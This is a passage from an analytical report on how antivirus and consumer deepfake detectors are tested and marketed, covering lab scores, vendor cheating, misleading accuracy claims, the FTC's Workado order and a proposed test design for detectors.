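Two European laboratories, AV-Comparatives in Austria and AV-TEST in Germany, publish most of the scores that sellers quote. In its *Malware Protection Test* (2026), AV-Comparatives had 20 products scan the same 10,000 recent malware files. With the computer online, the testers then ran any file that a product had not flagged, and counted a miss if the product failed to prevent or reverse the malware's changes within a set time. On average, the products stopped 99.79 percent of the files. The table shows six of the products.

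| Product | Missed, of 10,000 | False alarms | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norton Antivirus Plus | 3 | 9 | Advanced+ |
| Avast Free Antivirus | 3 | 9 | Advanced+ |
| McAfee Total Protection | 3 | 14 | Advanced |
| Bitdefender Total Security | 6 | 4 | Advanced+ |
| Microsoft Defender | 7 | 3 | Advanced+ |
| Trend Micro Internet Security | 91 | 8 | Tested |

AV-TEST's results are just as close together. In its March and April 2026 test, eight of 14 packages caught everything, and 12 earned the label "Top Product" (Selinger, 2026, *The best security solutions for Windows 11*). In May and June, the industry average detection rate was 99.9 percent on 224 brand-new attacks and 100 percent on 11,772 recent malware files (AV-TEST, 2026). Scores so close to the maximum can identify a bad product, but they give little basis for ranking the good ones.

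The tests also overstate how well the software works against an attacker who prepares. O'Callahan (2017), a former Firefox developer, pointed out that malware authors can keep changing a program until the main antivirus products no longer detect it. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that a fifth of real attacks use such malware and that no product stops them. A test score of 97 percent would then fall to 77.6 percent, and 99.9 percent to 79.9, so both products would miss more than a fifth of attacks.

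The age of the samples matters for the same reason. AV-Comparatives stopped collecting files at the start of February and ran the test in March, which gave the companies a month to learn about them. *Detection and Analysis of Drive-by Downloads and Malicious Websites* (2020) describes an older experiment in which researchers collected malware with a decoy computer and scanned the files twice, 30 days apart. Norton's detection rate rose from 66 to 90 percent and Kaspersky's from 91 to 98, but Trend Micro's rose only from 69 to 70. Both laboratories also run tests with live attacks from the web, which give the companies less time to learn about the threats.

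Testers must also choose which malware to use. Many researchers draw on VirusTotal, a website that scans uploaded files with dozens of antivirus programs. *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (2022) compared a month of VirusTotal's files with those that one security company's customers encountered. The company's software raised alerts on 1.9 million malicious files across 905,000 devices. VirusTotal received 14.8 million files that at least four antivirus programs flagged, nearly eight times as many. A random sample from VirusTotal could therefore consist largely of malware that few households would encounter. AV-Comparatives tries to avoid this by selecting common, recent malware and limiting near-identical variants.

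AV-Comparatives (2026) itself warns that a product with a perfect score in a test will not always protect against every threat on the web.

### Shared samples, false alarms and repeated tests

Early testers often used malware collections that were too small or that nobody had checked. In 1993, security professionals began a shared catalog, the WildList, which contained only malware they had seen spreading among real users. A product had to block every file on the list to earn the VB100 award from Virus Bulletin, a British tester (*VB100 Comparative Review*, 2017). The WildList came out only once a month, so it lagged behind current attacks. In 2013, the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include both testers and antivirus companies, created a list that updates in real time.

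Testers also scan harmless files and penalize false alarms, because a product that flagged every file would catch all malware, just as the always-fake baseline catches every deepfake. F-Secure and TotalAV stopped the most malware in the March 2026 test, but each raised 19 false alarms and so lost the top award. AV-TEST copied more than 1.5 million harmless applications onto each computer, and 13 of the 14 packages raised hardly any false alarms. The fourteenth, from EnigmaSoft, raised 15 false alarms and blocked two harmless programs, so it lost 2.5 of the six points in that category.

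Testers also repeat their tests. AV-TEST examines Windows products every two months, and Virus Bulletin (2016) printed each product's record over its last six and last 12 tests. Avira's premium product, for example, had passed nine of the last 12 and skipped the other three. One lucky result matters less in a long record, and readers can see when a company has chosen not to take part.

AMTSO has a standard for how testers should conduct and disclose their tests, and it lists tests publicly. AMTSO's *AV-Test Windows Consumer Test February 2026* (2026), for example, gives the test's ID number and the 16 companies whose products took part. This makes it hard for a laboratory to drop a company from the results unnoticed, but it doesn't show whether the laboratory chose good samples.

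Antivirus companies can also dispute individual results. In the forum thread *AVLab.pl Advanced In-The-Wild Malware Test in March 2026* (2026), a poster who appears to be the tester at AVLab, a Polish laboratory, describes how a score of 98 percent can become 99.8 percent. The company complains, the laboratory finds that some of the malware files do not work, and it removes them. This correction is legitimate, because broken files can't infect anyone. But companies have no reason to complain about broken files they caught, so corrections tend to push scores up.

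### Who pays the laboratories

Antivirus companies are also the laboratories' customers. According to AV-Comparatives' *Funding*, the laboratory does not charge them to enter its main public tests, but it sells them licenses for its award logos and advice after the tests. Since 2008 it has charged for services, including bug reports and lists of the malware samples. Its *Fee structure* says that all major testers get paid for their services and that the fees do not influence the results. The laboratory also receives public subsidies and accepts no advertising.

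The arrangement still gives a laboratory a reason to hand out awards, since no company would pay to display a logo from a test it did badly in. AV-Comparatives publishes poor results, such as the low rating for Trend Micro in March 2026, but the bias is easier to see in how the laboratories describe the winners. On a page about McAfee's awards for 2025, AV-Comparatives describes "a very successful year" and calls its certification "a guarantee of an effective and reliable product". The list at the bottom of the page shows that McAfee received only "Tested", the lowest rating, in the September malware test.

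Selinger (2026), announcing McAfee's three AV-TEST awards for 2025, wrote that AV-TEST gave 25 awards to 12 companies that year. Because there are 11 categories, an established company has a good chance of winning an award it can advertise.

### Qihoo's test versions and the NSS Labs lawsuit

A company can also cheat by giving the laboratory a better product than it gives its customers. In 2015, AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin withdrew all the certifications they had given the Chinese company Qihoo 360 that year. Qihoo's software could use four detection engines. According to the laboratories' joint statement, as recounted in Cluley's *Revealed*, every version Qihoo submitted had an engine from its rival Bitdefender switched on and Qihoo's own engine switched off. Customers got the reverse by default, which the laboratories said would give them "a considerably lower level of protection"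 and probably more false alarms (The Register, *CHEATER! Test labs out AV vendor for using rival's engine*, 2015).

Downloading the software from Qihoo's websites might not have exposed this, because the company had also posted the special versions in apparently public sections. Qihoo denied supplying a different version and stopped taking part in the three laboratories' tests, according to the South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute*. It also argued that all Chinese antivirus companies adjust their software for Western laboratories because Westerners behave differently online, according to Tom's Guide's *'Cheating' Chinese Antivirus Firm Blames Cultural Differences*. That argument comes close to admitting that Qihoo did supply a different version.

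Companies have also tried to control who may test their products. Some license agreements forbid customers to publish test results without permission. In 2018 NSS Labs, an American laboratory, sued AMTSO and several security companies, alleging that they had conspired to restrict independent testing through such terms and AMTSO's standard. The companies denied it, and the case ended without a trial. A standard that gives companies advance notice and a right to reply can make tests fairer, but it also gives them some influence over the testers.

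### Renewals and browsing data

Antivirus companies earned money in ways that had little to do with how well their software worked. A subscription that renews automatically brings in revenue even from customers who have forgotten about it. In 2009, New York's attorney general reached settlements with McAfee and with Symantec, which then owned Norton, over charging customers for renewals without making the terms clear. Britain's competition regulator began investigating the same practice in December 2018. In 2021, both brands promised the regulator that they would inform customers more clearly and refund the unused months to anyone who cancels after an automatic renewal. Both still charge much more from the second year on, so they earn more from a customer who forgets to cancel than from a new one.

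Avast also made money from the data its software collected. The FTC alleged that Avast gathered customers' browsing histories through its antivirus software and browser extensions and sold them through a subsidiary, Jumpshot, while promising to protect people from online tracking. The FTC's 2024 order banned Avast from selling browsing data from its products for advertising. Avast had closed Jumpshot several years earlier, before becoming part of Gen.

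The case matters for deepfake protection because a detector that scans automatically has to know which videos a person watches, and Avast now sells such a detector. Even if the sound never leaves the customer's computer, Avast could keep a record of which videos the detector scanned. Customers have only the privacy policy and the FTC's order to protect them against this.

### Microsoft's free Defender

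Free protection gradually weakened the main reason to buy antivirus software. Microsoft first offered a free program that people had to install, then built Defender into Windows 8. AV-Comparatives' *File Detection Test March 2016* (2016) used Microsoft's protection as a baseline to show what other companies' products added.

At first, other antivirus packages offered some protection beyond Microsoft's Defender. AV-TEST's *More protection for Windows 11* reports that Defender had trouble with brand-new malware in both months of a late-2022 test and scored 5.5 out of 6 for protection, while 12 other packages caught everything. By spring 2026, Defender had full marks in all three of AV-TEST's categories. It was also one of seven products out of 20 to get the top award in AV-Comparatives' *Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026), along with the free programs from Avast and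 AVG. Forum users quoting that report in *AV-Comparatives Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026) say that Defender blocked 99 percent of 400 attacks without a false alarm.

In the March 2026 malware test, Norton missed four fewer files per 10,000 than Defender. The participants in Montreal met about seven threats per person per year, counting toolbars. At that rate, a person using Defender instead of Norton would get one extra infection about every 360 years. Laboratory scores are poor guides to everyday use, so the real difference could be larger and could favor either product. But these results don't give a household a strong reason to pay for malware detection. Norton's score was identical to that of free Avast because the two use the same engine.

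Microsoft Defender took years to catch up with the paid antivirus suites, and it did not put them out of business. Their sellers now give other reasons to subscribe, such as identity monitoring, scam checks and deepfake detection. When the original product has become hard to tell from a free one, sellers benefit commercially from a new threat, whether or not the new feature works well. This incentive does not show that the feature is bad.

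### Malware, videos and the truth about a sample

Antivirus testers have a big advantage over people who test deepfake detectors, because they can run a suspicious file on an isolated computer and watch what it does. If it encrypts the user's documents or sends passwords to a stranger, it is malware, and a company that disagrees can repeat the experiment. A video has no comparable behavior to observe, so testers have to trace its origin or judge it by eye, and some items remain doubtful. Chandra and colleagues excluded the items they could not label.

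The difference is smaller for borderline cases. The toolbars in Montreal worked, but experts disagreed over whether they were threats. Most of the dispute over the Montreal software's 83 percent was about such items. These toolbars resemble the lightly edited war photographs in NewsGuard's audit, which had been altered with AI but showed real events. With deepfakes, a much larger share of the material may be borderline, because so much genuine video now passes through AI tools.

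Testers can avoid the problem by filming real clips and making fakes themselves, so they know which are which. But homemade fakes may differ from the ones scammers use, so the test would lose the realism that made the WildList useful. A good collection would probably need both homemade fakes and fakes taken from scams. For scam videos, testers could also record whether the offer was fraudulent, which is often easier to establish than whether an editor used AI.

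Deepfake detectors could fairly easily be tested for false alarms in the way antivirus software was. An antivirus product that wrongly flagged one file in 1,000 would have raised about 1,500 false alarms in AV-TEST's trial. Several of the image tests described earlier used no more than 60 real pictures. If deepfake detectors had to meet a similar standard to antivirus software, their makers would have to raise the detection thresholds, and the detectors would miss more fakes.

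A deepfake detector as accurate as antivirus software would still protect people less. Antivirus software can usually stop a malicious file without asking the user, while a deepfake warning works only if the viewer heeds it. Antivirus companies can also learn from their misses more easily. Once someone sends in a missed file, the company can confirm that it is malicious and update every customer's software, as the 30-day experiment suggests. Someone fooled by a fake video may never report it, and one more example will not necessarily help a detector recognize the next fake from the same generator.

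Scammers can use O'Callahan's trick at least as easily as malware authors can. They could play a new video on a PC with Norton installed, or upload it to RealCheck during the free trial, and change the voice until the warning disappears. A detector's score on last month's fakes would not measure how often this works.

Special test versions of deepfake detectors would also be harder to catch. Qihoo had to ship a program, which the laboratories could take apart and compare with the one customers used. A cloud detector's model stays on the company's servers, so the company could send a known tester's clips to a larger model than the one customers get. To check for this, a laboratory would have to buy ordinary subscriptions under names the company doesn't recognize and submit the same clips through those and its known account.

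## Why buyers cannot judge detectors, and what the law requires of sellers

Households can't buy several detectors and test them on the same clips, as a laboratory can, so they have to rely on advertisements, reviews and their own experience, none of which reveals much about accuracy. Sellers therefore gain little from improvements in accuracy that customers won't notice.

### A market for lemons

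The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 in *The Market for "Lemons"*, a paper about used cars. Sellers know whether their car is a lemon (a bad car), but buyers don't, so buyers offer a price that reflects the average car. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average car on sale gets worse and the price falls again.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a good detector is worth $60 a year to a household and costs $40 to provide, because its maker keeps collecting new fakes and retraining the model. A poor detector is worth $10 and costs $5. Buyers cannot tell them apart and think either is equally likely, so they will pay at most $35. At that price, the maker of the good detector loses $5 per customer, while the maker of the poor one earns $30. Once the maker of the good detector leaves the market, buyers who realize this will pay no more than $10.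 Many of them would have paid $50 for a detector they knew was good, and its maker would have profited at that price.

In this example, the good detector stays on the market only if buyers believe at least 60 percent of the detectors on sale are good (0.6 × $60 + 0.4 × $10 = $40).

Real buyers may be more trusting. If they believe every advertisement, both detectors sell for $60, and the poor one is much more profitable. The maker of the good detector could then raise its profit by skipping a round of retraining. This is probably the greater danger with antivirus suites, because most customers have other reasons to subscribe and won't leave over a feature they can't evaluate.

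Chris Mufarrige, the FTC's head of consumer protection, said in April 2025 that misleading claims about AI make it harder for legitimate companies to reach consumers. Paid detectors still usually beat free ones in tests, so the market has not collapsed as Akerlof's model would predict in the extreme case. But the same tests showed that very poor products were sold alongside good ones.

### What customers learn from using a detector

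People who buy a deepfake detector may never find out whether it works, whereas people who buy a used car find out within months whether it is a lemon. Someone who encounters no scam deepfakes cannot tell a perfect detector from one that never works. Even someone who sees one every 20 days, as in the earlier example, sees only about 18 a year. A detector that catches 90 percent of them gives about 16 correct warnings, and one that catches 30 percent gives about five. Because the customer doesn't know how many scams there were, five warnings may simply suggest that there were few. The worse detector also interrupts less, which makes it more pleasant to use.

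Customers notice a miss if they lose money, but few will lose any. Suppose 1 percent of households lose money to scams in a year without a detector, and 0.8 percent with a good one. Of 1,000 people who post a rating after a year, ten would have lost money if their detector did nothing, and eight if it was a good one. Star ratings could not show so small a difference. In the Montreal antivirus study, participants whose software had missed a threat rated it almost as highly as the others did.

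### Reputation, business customers and published tests

Gen and McAfee have valuable brands and could lose renewals of the whole suite in a scandal over a detector, so they have a reason not to sell one that would embarrass them. This incentive works only if somebody exposes the failure, and customers are unlikely to do so. The FTC, for example, challenged LifeLock's promise of prompt alerts.

Business customers can judge detectors much better than households can. A bank can test several on recordings of calls that it later confirmed as fraudulent or genuine, then write the required accuracy into the contract. ScamAI offers companies detection with guaranteed speed and accuracy. Households benefit from the bank's testing if they get the same model, but may not if they get a smaller one that runs on a laptop.

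Published tests also put pressure on sellers, and companies that do well advertise their results. Hiya had the lowest average equal error rate on the Speech Deepfake Arena, a public ranking of voice detectors on 14 sets of recordings, and promotes that result. This average uses a separate ideal threshold for each set of recordings, while a product has to use one threshold for everything. The ranking also gives a pooled rate, which applies a single threshold to all the recordings and is closer to what a customer would experience.

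Sellers can quote a fair test selectively. On its *AI Image Detector* page, AI or Not says that NewsGuard "rated it the best" and quotes the words "a perfect 100 percent". Further down, the company explains that this score refers to 15 heavily altered images, but a perfect score on so few images is weak evidence. The company doesn't mention that its detector wrongly flagged an authentic photograph, although false alarms were the main subject of the audit by Blachez and colleagues.

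Some sellers publish evidence of problems in their industry. ScamAI has released 847 fakes made with eight commercial face-swapping tools, and reports that detectors' AUC is more than 30 points lower on them than on academic test sets. Publishing this is useful to other researchers and candid for a company that sells detection, but it also helps ScamAI sell its own product, which it presents as ready for real-world fakes.

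### What the advertised percentages measure

Most buyers see a single percentage. Three companies' figures look comparable until one asks what each company measured.

| Seller | Advertised accuracy | Stated basis | Independent results |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAfee | 96% (August 2024) | None, beyond the size of the training set | None published |
| AI or Not | 98.9% | Its own test on public academic images | 89% on political images, 75% on political videos |
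| ScamAI | 95.3% (May 2026) | None, but "varies by media type and attack technique" | 6 of 15 real war photographs flagged as fake |

None of the three gives a threshold or a false-alarm rate with its figure.

The 96 percent comes from McAfee's *Introducing World’s First Automatic and AI-powered Deepfake Detector*, which announced a detector for English audio. McAfee wrote that it had trained the model on close to 200,000 samples. That describes how much material the model learned from, but not how it performed on recordings it had never met. Without the test data, a buyer cannot tell which of several very different detectors the figure describes:

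- If half the test recordings were fake, the detector may have been right on 96 percent of the fakes and 96 percent of the real ones.
- If 90 percent were fake, it could have caught every fake and wrongly flagged 40 percent of the real recordings.
- If only 4 percent were fake, a program that never gave a warning would also score 96 percent.

There is no reason to suspect McAfee of the last two. But even under the first, which is the most natural reading, only about 2 percent of warnings would be correct if one video in 1,000 were a scam deepfake. The figure is also more than two years old, and both McAfee's detector and the speech generators have probably changed since.

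AI or Not's *AI Video Detector API* page advertises "98.9% AI Detection Accuracy", and a note underneath discloses that the company measured this on images, both real and AI-generated. In a May 2026 press release, AI or Not omitted the note and attributed 98.9 percent accuracy to the models behind its checks of images, text, audio, video and deepfakes. In the Purdue test, its video tool barely distinguished real videos from fake ones.

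The academic images are a further weakness, because old or easy test sets make detectors look more accurate than they are, as Chandra and colleagues found with free detectors. AI or Not's models may well handle fakes from the web better than the free detectors do, but its figure is not evidence of that.

ScamAI advertises "95.3% detection accuracy", which could mean the share of all verdicts that are right or only the share of fakes caught. If it meant that 95.3 percent of real images also pass, the chance of wrongly flagging at least six of NewsGuard's 15 real war photographs would be about one in 27,000, assuming independent errors. Either the figure is a poor guide to false alarms, or NewsGuard's photographs were much harder than ScamAI's own test images. ScamAI's co-founder, Dennis Ng, favored the second explanation. He told NewsGuard that detectors generally need high resolution to recognize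 a real image, and that ScamAI could adjust its models for particular uses. The need for high resolution matters to buyers who want to check blurry pictures from a family chat.

By August 2026, ScamAI was advertising Halo, a new detector for video calls, as 98.2 percent accurate in under four seconds, according to ThreatCluster's *Real-time Deepfake Detection Solution Launched by Scam AI* (2026). The announcement also includes a warning of $40 billion in deepfake fraud against businesses by 2027, which apparently misstates Deloitte's forecast for all American fraud.

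These three companies are not unusual. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, warns in a guide that most online detectors come with too little information about their development for users to evaluate the results. A seller could make an informative claim in two lines, for example that its detector caught 410 of 500 scam videos from the previous month, raised two false alarms on 6,300 harmless ones, and works only in English.

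### Affiliate lists and awards

People who search for the best deepfake detector will probably find a list on a website that earns affiliate commissions, which sellers pay when a reader buys through one of the site's links. Suppose that 1,000 readers follow such links, 30 of them subscribe, and the commission is $30 (an invented figure). The site earns $900, but it would have earned nothing if it had told those readers that no product had yet been shown to work.

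*Best AI Deepfake and Scam Detection Tools for Security in 2026* (Gonzales, 2026), published on the website eSecurity Planet, recommends five products. The first three come from McAfee, Norton and Bitdefender, all affiliate partners of the site. Gonzales discloses this and writes that the partners' tools were "prioritized only when they demonstrated legitimate capabilities in deepfake detection or media protection". The site also says its recommendations are editorially independent, and Gonzales does not name the companies behind the last two products as partners.

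Gonzales says he tried live tools when they were available, but he gives no results, so readers can't tell what the partners demonstrated. Some of the advice is wrong or out of date. The list, dated April 2026, still presents McAfee's detector as a $9.99 product for Lenovo computers, although McAfee had added it to its suites long before then. It also tells readers to turn on Norton's scam call detection "to catch voice deepfakes mid-call", but Norton's call filter works before the user answers.

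Awards can rest on even less evidence. The review site Expert Consumers named McAfee's Scam Detector its top choice in a press release, *Best Scam Protection Software (2025)* (2025). The release describes no test and names no competitor, but it repeats several alarming figures from McAfee's own survey. It discloses at the end that Expert Consumers, "as an affiliate", may earn commissions from sales through its links. The site may therefore profit when the award persuades someone to buy, though this does not mean McAfee paid for the award. A person who sees only the headline in a search result will not know about the commissions.

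Although it appears on an affiliate site, *Best antivirus with deepfake protection in 2026* (2026) states that no public laboratory test of these detectors existed as of May 2026, and that anyone who names a leader by laboratory score "is making it up". It also reports that the site ran no deepfake test of its own. It separates real detectors from chatbots that check suspicious messages and from ordinary web filters, and one of its five picks is free. It still ranks Norton first, but because Norton covers the most devices, which readers can check. It is less careful about the threat, since it attributes the FBI's whole $893 million in losses to cloned voices, deepfake videos and AI-generated documents.

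### Workado's 98 percent

The FTC has challenged an accuracy claim by Workado, an Arizona seller of AI detection formerly called Content at Scale AI. Workado advertised that its detector could distinguish AI-written text from human writing with 98.3 percent accuracy. People could check a limited amount of text for free, and for about a year from September 2023, Workado sold unlimited use for $49 a month.

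According to the FTC's *Complaint*, students in Norway built the model behind Workado's detector for an undergraduate thesis and posted it online for anyone to use. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado told customers that the model was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays, and never tested it on the marketing text that many of them submitted. The company presented false alarms as a strength, claiming that the detector "will even flag human-written text as AI if it sounds robotic". Customers could use Workado's paraphrasing tool to rewrite text that the detector flagged.

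The 98.3 percent came from the students' test on academic text. They had also published results for other kinds of text, where the model's best accuracy was 74.5 percent and it caught only 53.2 percent of the AI-written passages. The FTC's press release calls 53 percent the detector's "accuracy rate", but that figure is its sensitivity, the share of AI-written passages it caught. If half the passages were AI-written and the 74.5 and 53.2 percent figures came from the same test, the model correctly identified about 96 percent of the human-written passages.

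Mufarrige said that the product "did no better than a coin toss". That is roughly true for a marketer checking whether a detector will catch AI-written copy. It is unfair as a general description, because a coin toss would wrongly label half of all human writers' work as AI-written. The mistake doesn't justify Workado's advertising, because 74.5 percent is still far below the advertised 98.

### The order and its standard of evidence

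Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC announced the proposed terms in April 2025 and made them final in August, voting 3–0 each time. For 20 years, the FTC's *Decision and Order* allows Workado to make claims about how well a product detects AI-made or AI-altered content only if they are not misleading and the company already has "competent and reliable evidence" for them. Workado also had to email its subscribers about the settlement, and it must send the FTC yearly compliance reports. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) mentions detectors for images and video, so the order would cover a deepfake detector if Workado ever sold one.

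Competent and reliable evidence means tests or research that qualified people have conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession generally accepts as accurate. There must be enough of it, and it must be good and recent enough to support the claim. Recent evidence matters for detectors because a valid test result can go out of date when scammers adopt a new generator.

The order also lists the records that Workado must keep for any test it relies on. They include:

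- the test data, where it came from, and how much of it was fake
- the reasons why that data suits the way customers will use the product
- the steps taken to keep training material out of the test
- the statistical analysis, including counts of each kind of right and wrong verdict

These are almost exactly the facts missing from the three advertised percentages above.

But the public cannot see these records. Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to require testing by an outside party, and the second also wanted Workado to disclose its detector's efficacy on its website. The FTC declined, saying the order already dealt adequately with the conduct. The most useful provision for buyers would have been a duty, described in the FTC's earlier analysis for public comment, to post a summary of the evidence online within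 a day of making a claim. Neither the proposed nor the final version of the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025) contains that duty, but both refer to it by name, so it was probably in an earlier draft.

Workado did not have to pay anything, as the watchdog group Truth in Advertising noted. A customer who had spent nearly $600 on a full year's subscription would have received an email but no refund. Workado could owe up to $53,088 for each future violation, but a company that exaggerates for the first time may face little more than an order to stop.

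### Other sellers and other countries

The order binds only Workado. Other sellers in the United States fall under the general ban on deceptive practices in section 5 of the FTC Act, which the FTC applies to performance claims that a company could not support when it made them. Sellers must have evidence for such claims but need not publish it, so McAfee may have tested its 96 percent figure rigorously without showing customers the results. No public FTC case concerns the figures that McAfee, AI or Not or ScamAI advertises.

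Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) advises the law firm's clients that the standard of evidence for AI performance claims is still developing and will probably require information about both training and testing. The FTC has acted against exaggerated claims about other AI products, including Evolv's security scanners and IntelliVision's facial recognition, which IntelliVision had advertised as free of gender and racial bias (FTC case summaries). In August 2026, it finalized orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 over a supposed AI marketing service called "Active Listening" (FTC, 2026), but none of these cases involved a deepfake detector.

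British and European rules also put the burden of proof on the seller. Britain's advertising code requires companies to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before publishing them. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the competition regulator can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover for misleading consumers. In the European Union, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive allows courts and regulators to demand evidence for a factual claim and to treat the claim as inaccurate if the company can't provide it. No regulator appears to have used these powers against a seller of deepfake detection, and the powers don't give an ordinary buyer a way to compare two products.

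### A model from fake shops

AV-Comparatives already tests one kind of consumer scam protection in a way that buyers can understand. Its *Fake-Shops Detection Certification 2025* (2025) tested products on an ordinary Windows 11 computer against 500 randomly chosen fraudulent shopping sites that were still online and 100 popular legitimate shops. To pass, a product had to detect at least 80 percent of the fake shops with no false alarms, which Norton 360 Deluxe did.

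The laboratory concedes that 80 percent may seem modest but says few products can reach it. AV-Comparatives' earlier *Fake-Shops Detection Test June 2024* (2024) supports this, since very few of the 35 products tested gave reasonable protection. Most seemed to rely on lists of known fake shops, some of them out of date. The laboratory said it hoped the test would encourage companies to improve, and a public test with a clear pass mark gives them a commercial reason to.

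The false-alarm check is weaker than it looks, because a product that wrongly blocks 3 percent of legitimate shops would still have about a 5 percent chance of getting all 100 right. Popular shops are also easy to recognize. A small, honest shop that is unfamiliar is more likely to trigger a false alarm and has more to lose from one.

No comparable scheme exists for consumer deepfake detectors. *Best antivirus with deepfake protection in 2026* reports that, as of May 2026, none of four well-known laboratories (AV-TEST, AV-Comparatives, SE Labs and MRG Effitas) had published a ranking of them. The US standards agency, NIST, evaluates AI-content detectors, but not the apps and suites that households buy.

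### A test for consumer deepfake detectors

A laboratory could adapt the fake-shop test with a collection like this one:

| Clips | Number | What they would show |
|---|---|---|
| Scam deepfakes found in the past month | 300 | Detection of what customers are likely to meet |
| New fakes made by the laboratory | 200 | Detection of known generators, with no doubt about the right answer |
| Genuine interviews, news and home recordings | 4,000 | False alarms in ordinary viewing |
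| Harmless videos with synthetic narration | 1,500 | Whether the product treats every artificial voice as a scam |
| Honest investment and charity appeals | 800 | False alarms on the videos that most resemble scams |

The genuine recordings should include people reading AI-written scripts. The New York Times tried this with a reporter, and every detector correctly classified the voice as real.

With 500 fakes, a score of 80 percent would be accurate to within about 3.5 percentage points. With 6,300 harmless clips, the laboratory could permit two false alarms, which is fairer than permitting none. If it played only 3,000 clips and failed any product that raised even one false alarm, a very good detector that errs once in 5,000 clips would fail almost half the time. Under the 6,300-clip rule, the laboratory could be equally confident that a passing product errs less than once in 1,000 clips,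 and the very good detector would pass 87 percent of the time. At 30 seconds per clip, one laptop would need a little over two days to play them all.

The laboratory should score each product against what its seller promises. McAfee promises to identify AI-generated audio, so its notice on a synthetic cooking video would be correct, while a scam warning from Norton on the same video would be a false alarm. The laboratory should therefore report results separately for each row of the table, because a combined false-alarm rate would depend on how many difficult clips it happened to include.

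The clips must also reach the product the way they would reach a customer. Automatic scanning works only on certain sites, and moderators remove scam videos from those sites when they find them. The laboratory could test videos that are still online, as AV-Comparatives did with shops, or ask a platform for permission to host copies that the public can't see. It should use retail subscriptions and default settings on several ordinary computers. If a product never scans a clip because it doesn't support the language or site, the customer gets no warning. The laboratory should therefore count the clip as a miss, but report it separately from fakes that the product scanned but did not flag.

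Sellers should not receive the clips before the test. Afterward they need enough detail to challenge a wrong label, and any correction should apply to every product, including those that benefited from the mistake. Besides a pass or fail, the laboratory should publish how many real and how many fake clips each product judged correctly and incorrectly. Otherwise, if the pass mark is 80 percent, a company gets no credit for reaching 95.

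A certificate would also need an expiry date. A detector may need retraining for each new generation of synthetic voices, so a pass from October would be poor evidence that it still works the following summer. A list of fake shops also goes out of date within weeks, but a company can update the list without changing its software.

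## Free alternatives and the value of a subscription

Until a laboratory runs such a test, households can compare a subscription with free protections that are easier to understand. These include credit freezes, removal of intimate images, Microsoft Defender, two family habits, warnings built into phones, tools that look for an AI company's own marks, and checks by banks.

### Calling back and asking for a passphrase

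If a relative calls in distress and asks for money, the FTC advises people not to trust the voice and to call the relative on a number they know, or to try other family members or friends if there is no answer. This works however good the clone is, because a scammer who fakes the number on the screen doesn't receive calls made to it. The exception is a SIM swap, in which a thief gets the phone company to move someone's number to the thief's SIM card. The FBI received only 971 complaints about SIM swaps in 2025.

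Calling back fails more often because the relative doesn't pick up. Scammers may deliberately strike while the person they imitate is abroad, according to WeLiveSecurity, a site run by the antivirus company ESET. A passphrase still works in that case. The family agrees on it in person, and anyone who gets an alarming call asks for it. PC Gamer's example of the FBI's version of this advice is the question "What does the donkey say to the aardvark?" Pets' names and favorite teams are poor choices because scammers can find them on social media. ESET calls the passphrase a "fantastic, free option", even though the company sells security software.

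People can forget the passphrase or be too frightened to ask for it. The National Cybersecurity Alliance suggests practicing it occasionally, perhaps as a game. Some people would pay without asking anything. In a survey that FF News reported alongside Starling Bank's passphrase campaign, 8 percent said they would send the money even if the call seemed strange.

No published trial appears to have measured how much money either habit saves. The case for them rests on logic and anecdotes, such as the Ferrari call described earlier. In *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), an interview study with blind and low-vision people, one participant's family adopted code words after fake emergency calls reached older people she knew. Listening more carefully is a poor substitute, because in an experiment cited in *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025), listeners took a cloned voice for the real person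 about 80 percent of the time.

*CallShield* (2026) describes a research system that automates the passphrase. Two relatives' phones store the same secret key. During a call, the caller's phone uses the key to compute a short code and sends it as sound, and the other phone checks the code with its own copy of the key. A scammer who has cloned a relative's voice but lacks the key fails the check, as does a real relative calling from a borrowed phone.

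### Warnings built into phones

Google's fake call detection, the silent check between two phones described earlier, requires Google's phone app on both phones. It also requires Android 12 or later, Google's contacts and messages apps, and RCS, the messaging standard that carries the signal, according to *How Android helps keep you safe from impersonation scams* (Lynch, Kensinger and Schetrit, 2026). It therefore doesn't cover family members who use iPhones.

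Google's other free feature, Scam Detection, analyzes what the caller says, so it doesn't matter whether the voice is human or synthetic. If a caller demands gift cards to complete a delivery, for example, the phone sounds an alert, vibrates and displays a warning (Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android*). The feature works on Pixel phones in 12 countries and on Samsung's Galaxy S26 in the United States (Google's *Staying One Step Ahead*). Users have to turn it on, and Google warns in *Use Scam Detection* that it is "not 100% accurate".

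9to5Google's *Scam Detection comes to Samsung’s S26 Phone app* reports that Scam Detection on the Galaxy S26 ignores calls from anyone in the user's contacts. If a scammer clones the voice of the user's mother, who has an iPhone, and also fakes her number, neither Scam Detection nor fake call detection will help. Galaxy owners may also have to choose between the two features, because Scam Detection runs in Samsung's phone app and fake call detection needs Google's.

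Google says Scam Detection is helping "millions of users", which, like a count of detections, is not a measure of losses prevented.

### Looking for an AI company's mark

Provenance checks look for a mark that an AI company has put in its own output. Content Credentials are a signed record attached to the file, showing which tool made or edited it and when. Taking a screenshot can remove them. SynthID, from Google DeepMind, is an invisible watermark in the picture or sound itself, so it survives more changes but carries less information. OpenAI now puts both in its images and SynthID in its audio, as it announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

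Anyone can upload a file to OpenAI's verification page, or give it to Google's Gemini and ask whether AI made it. IT Brief New Zealand reported that people had used Gemini's check 50 million times. Meta and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, offer free checkers for content from their own tools.

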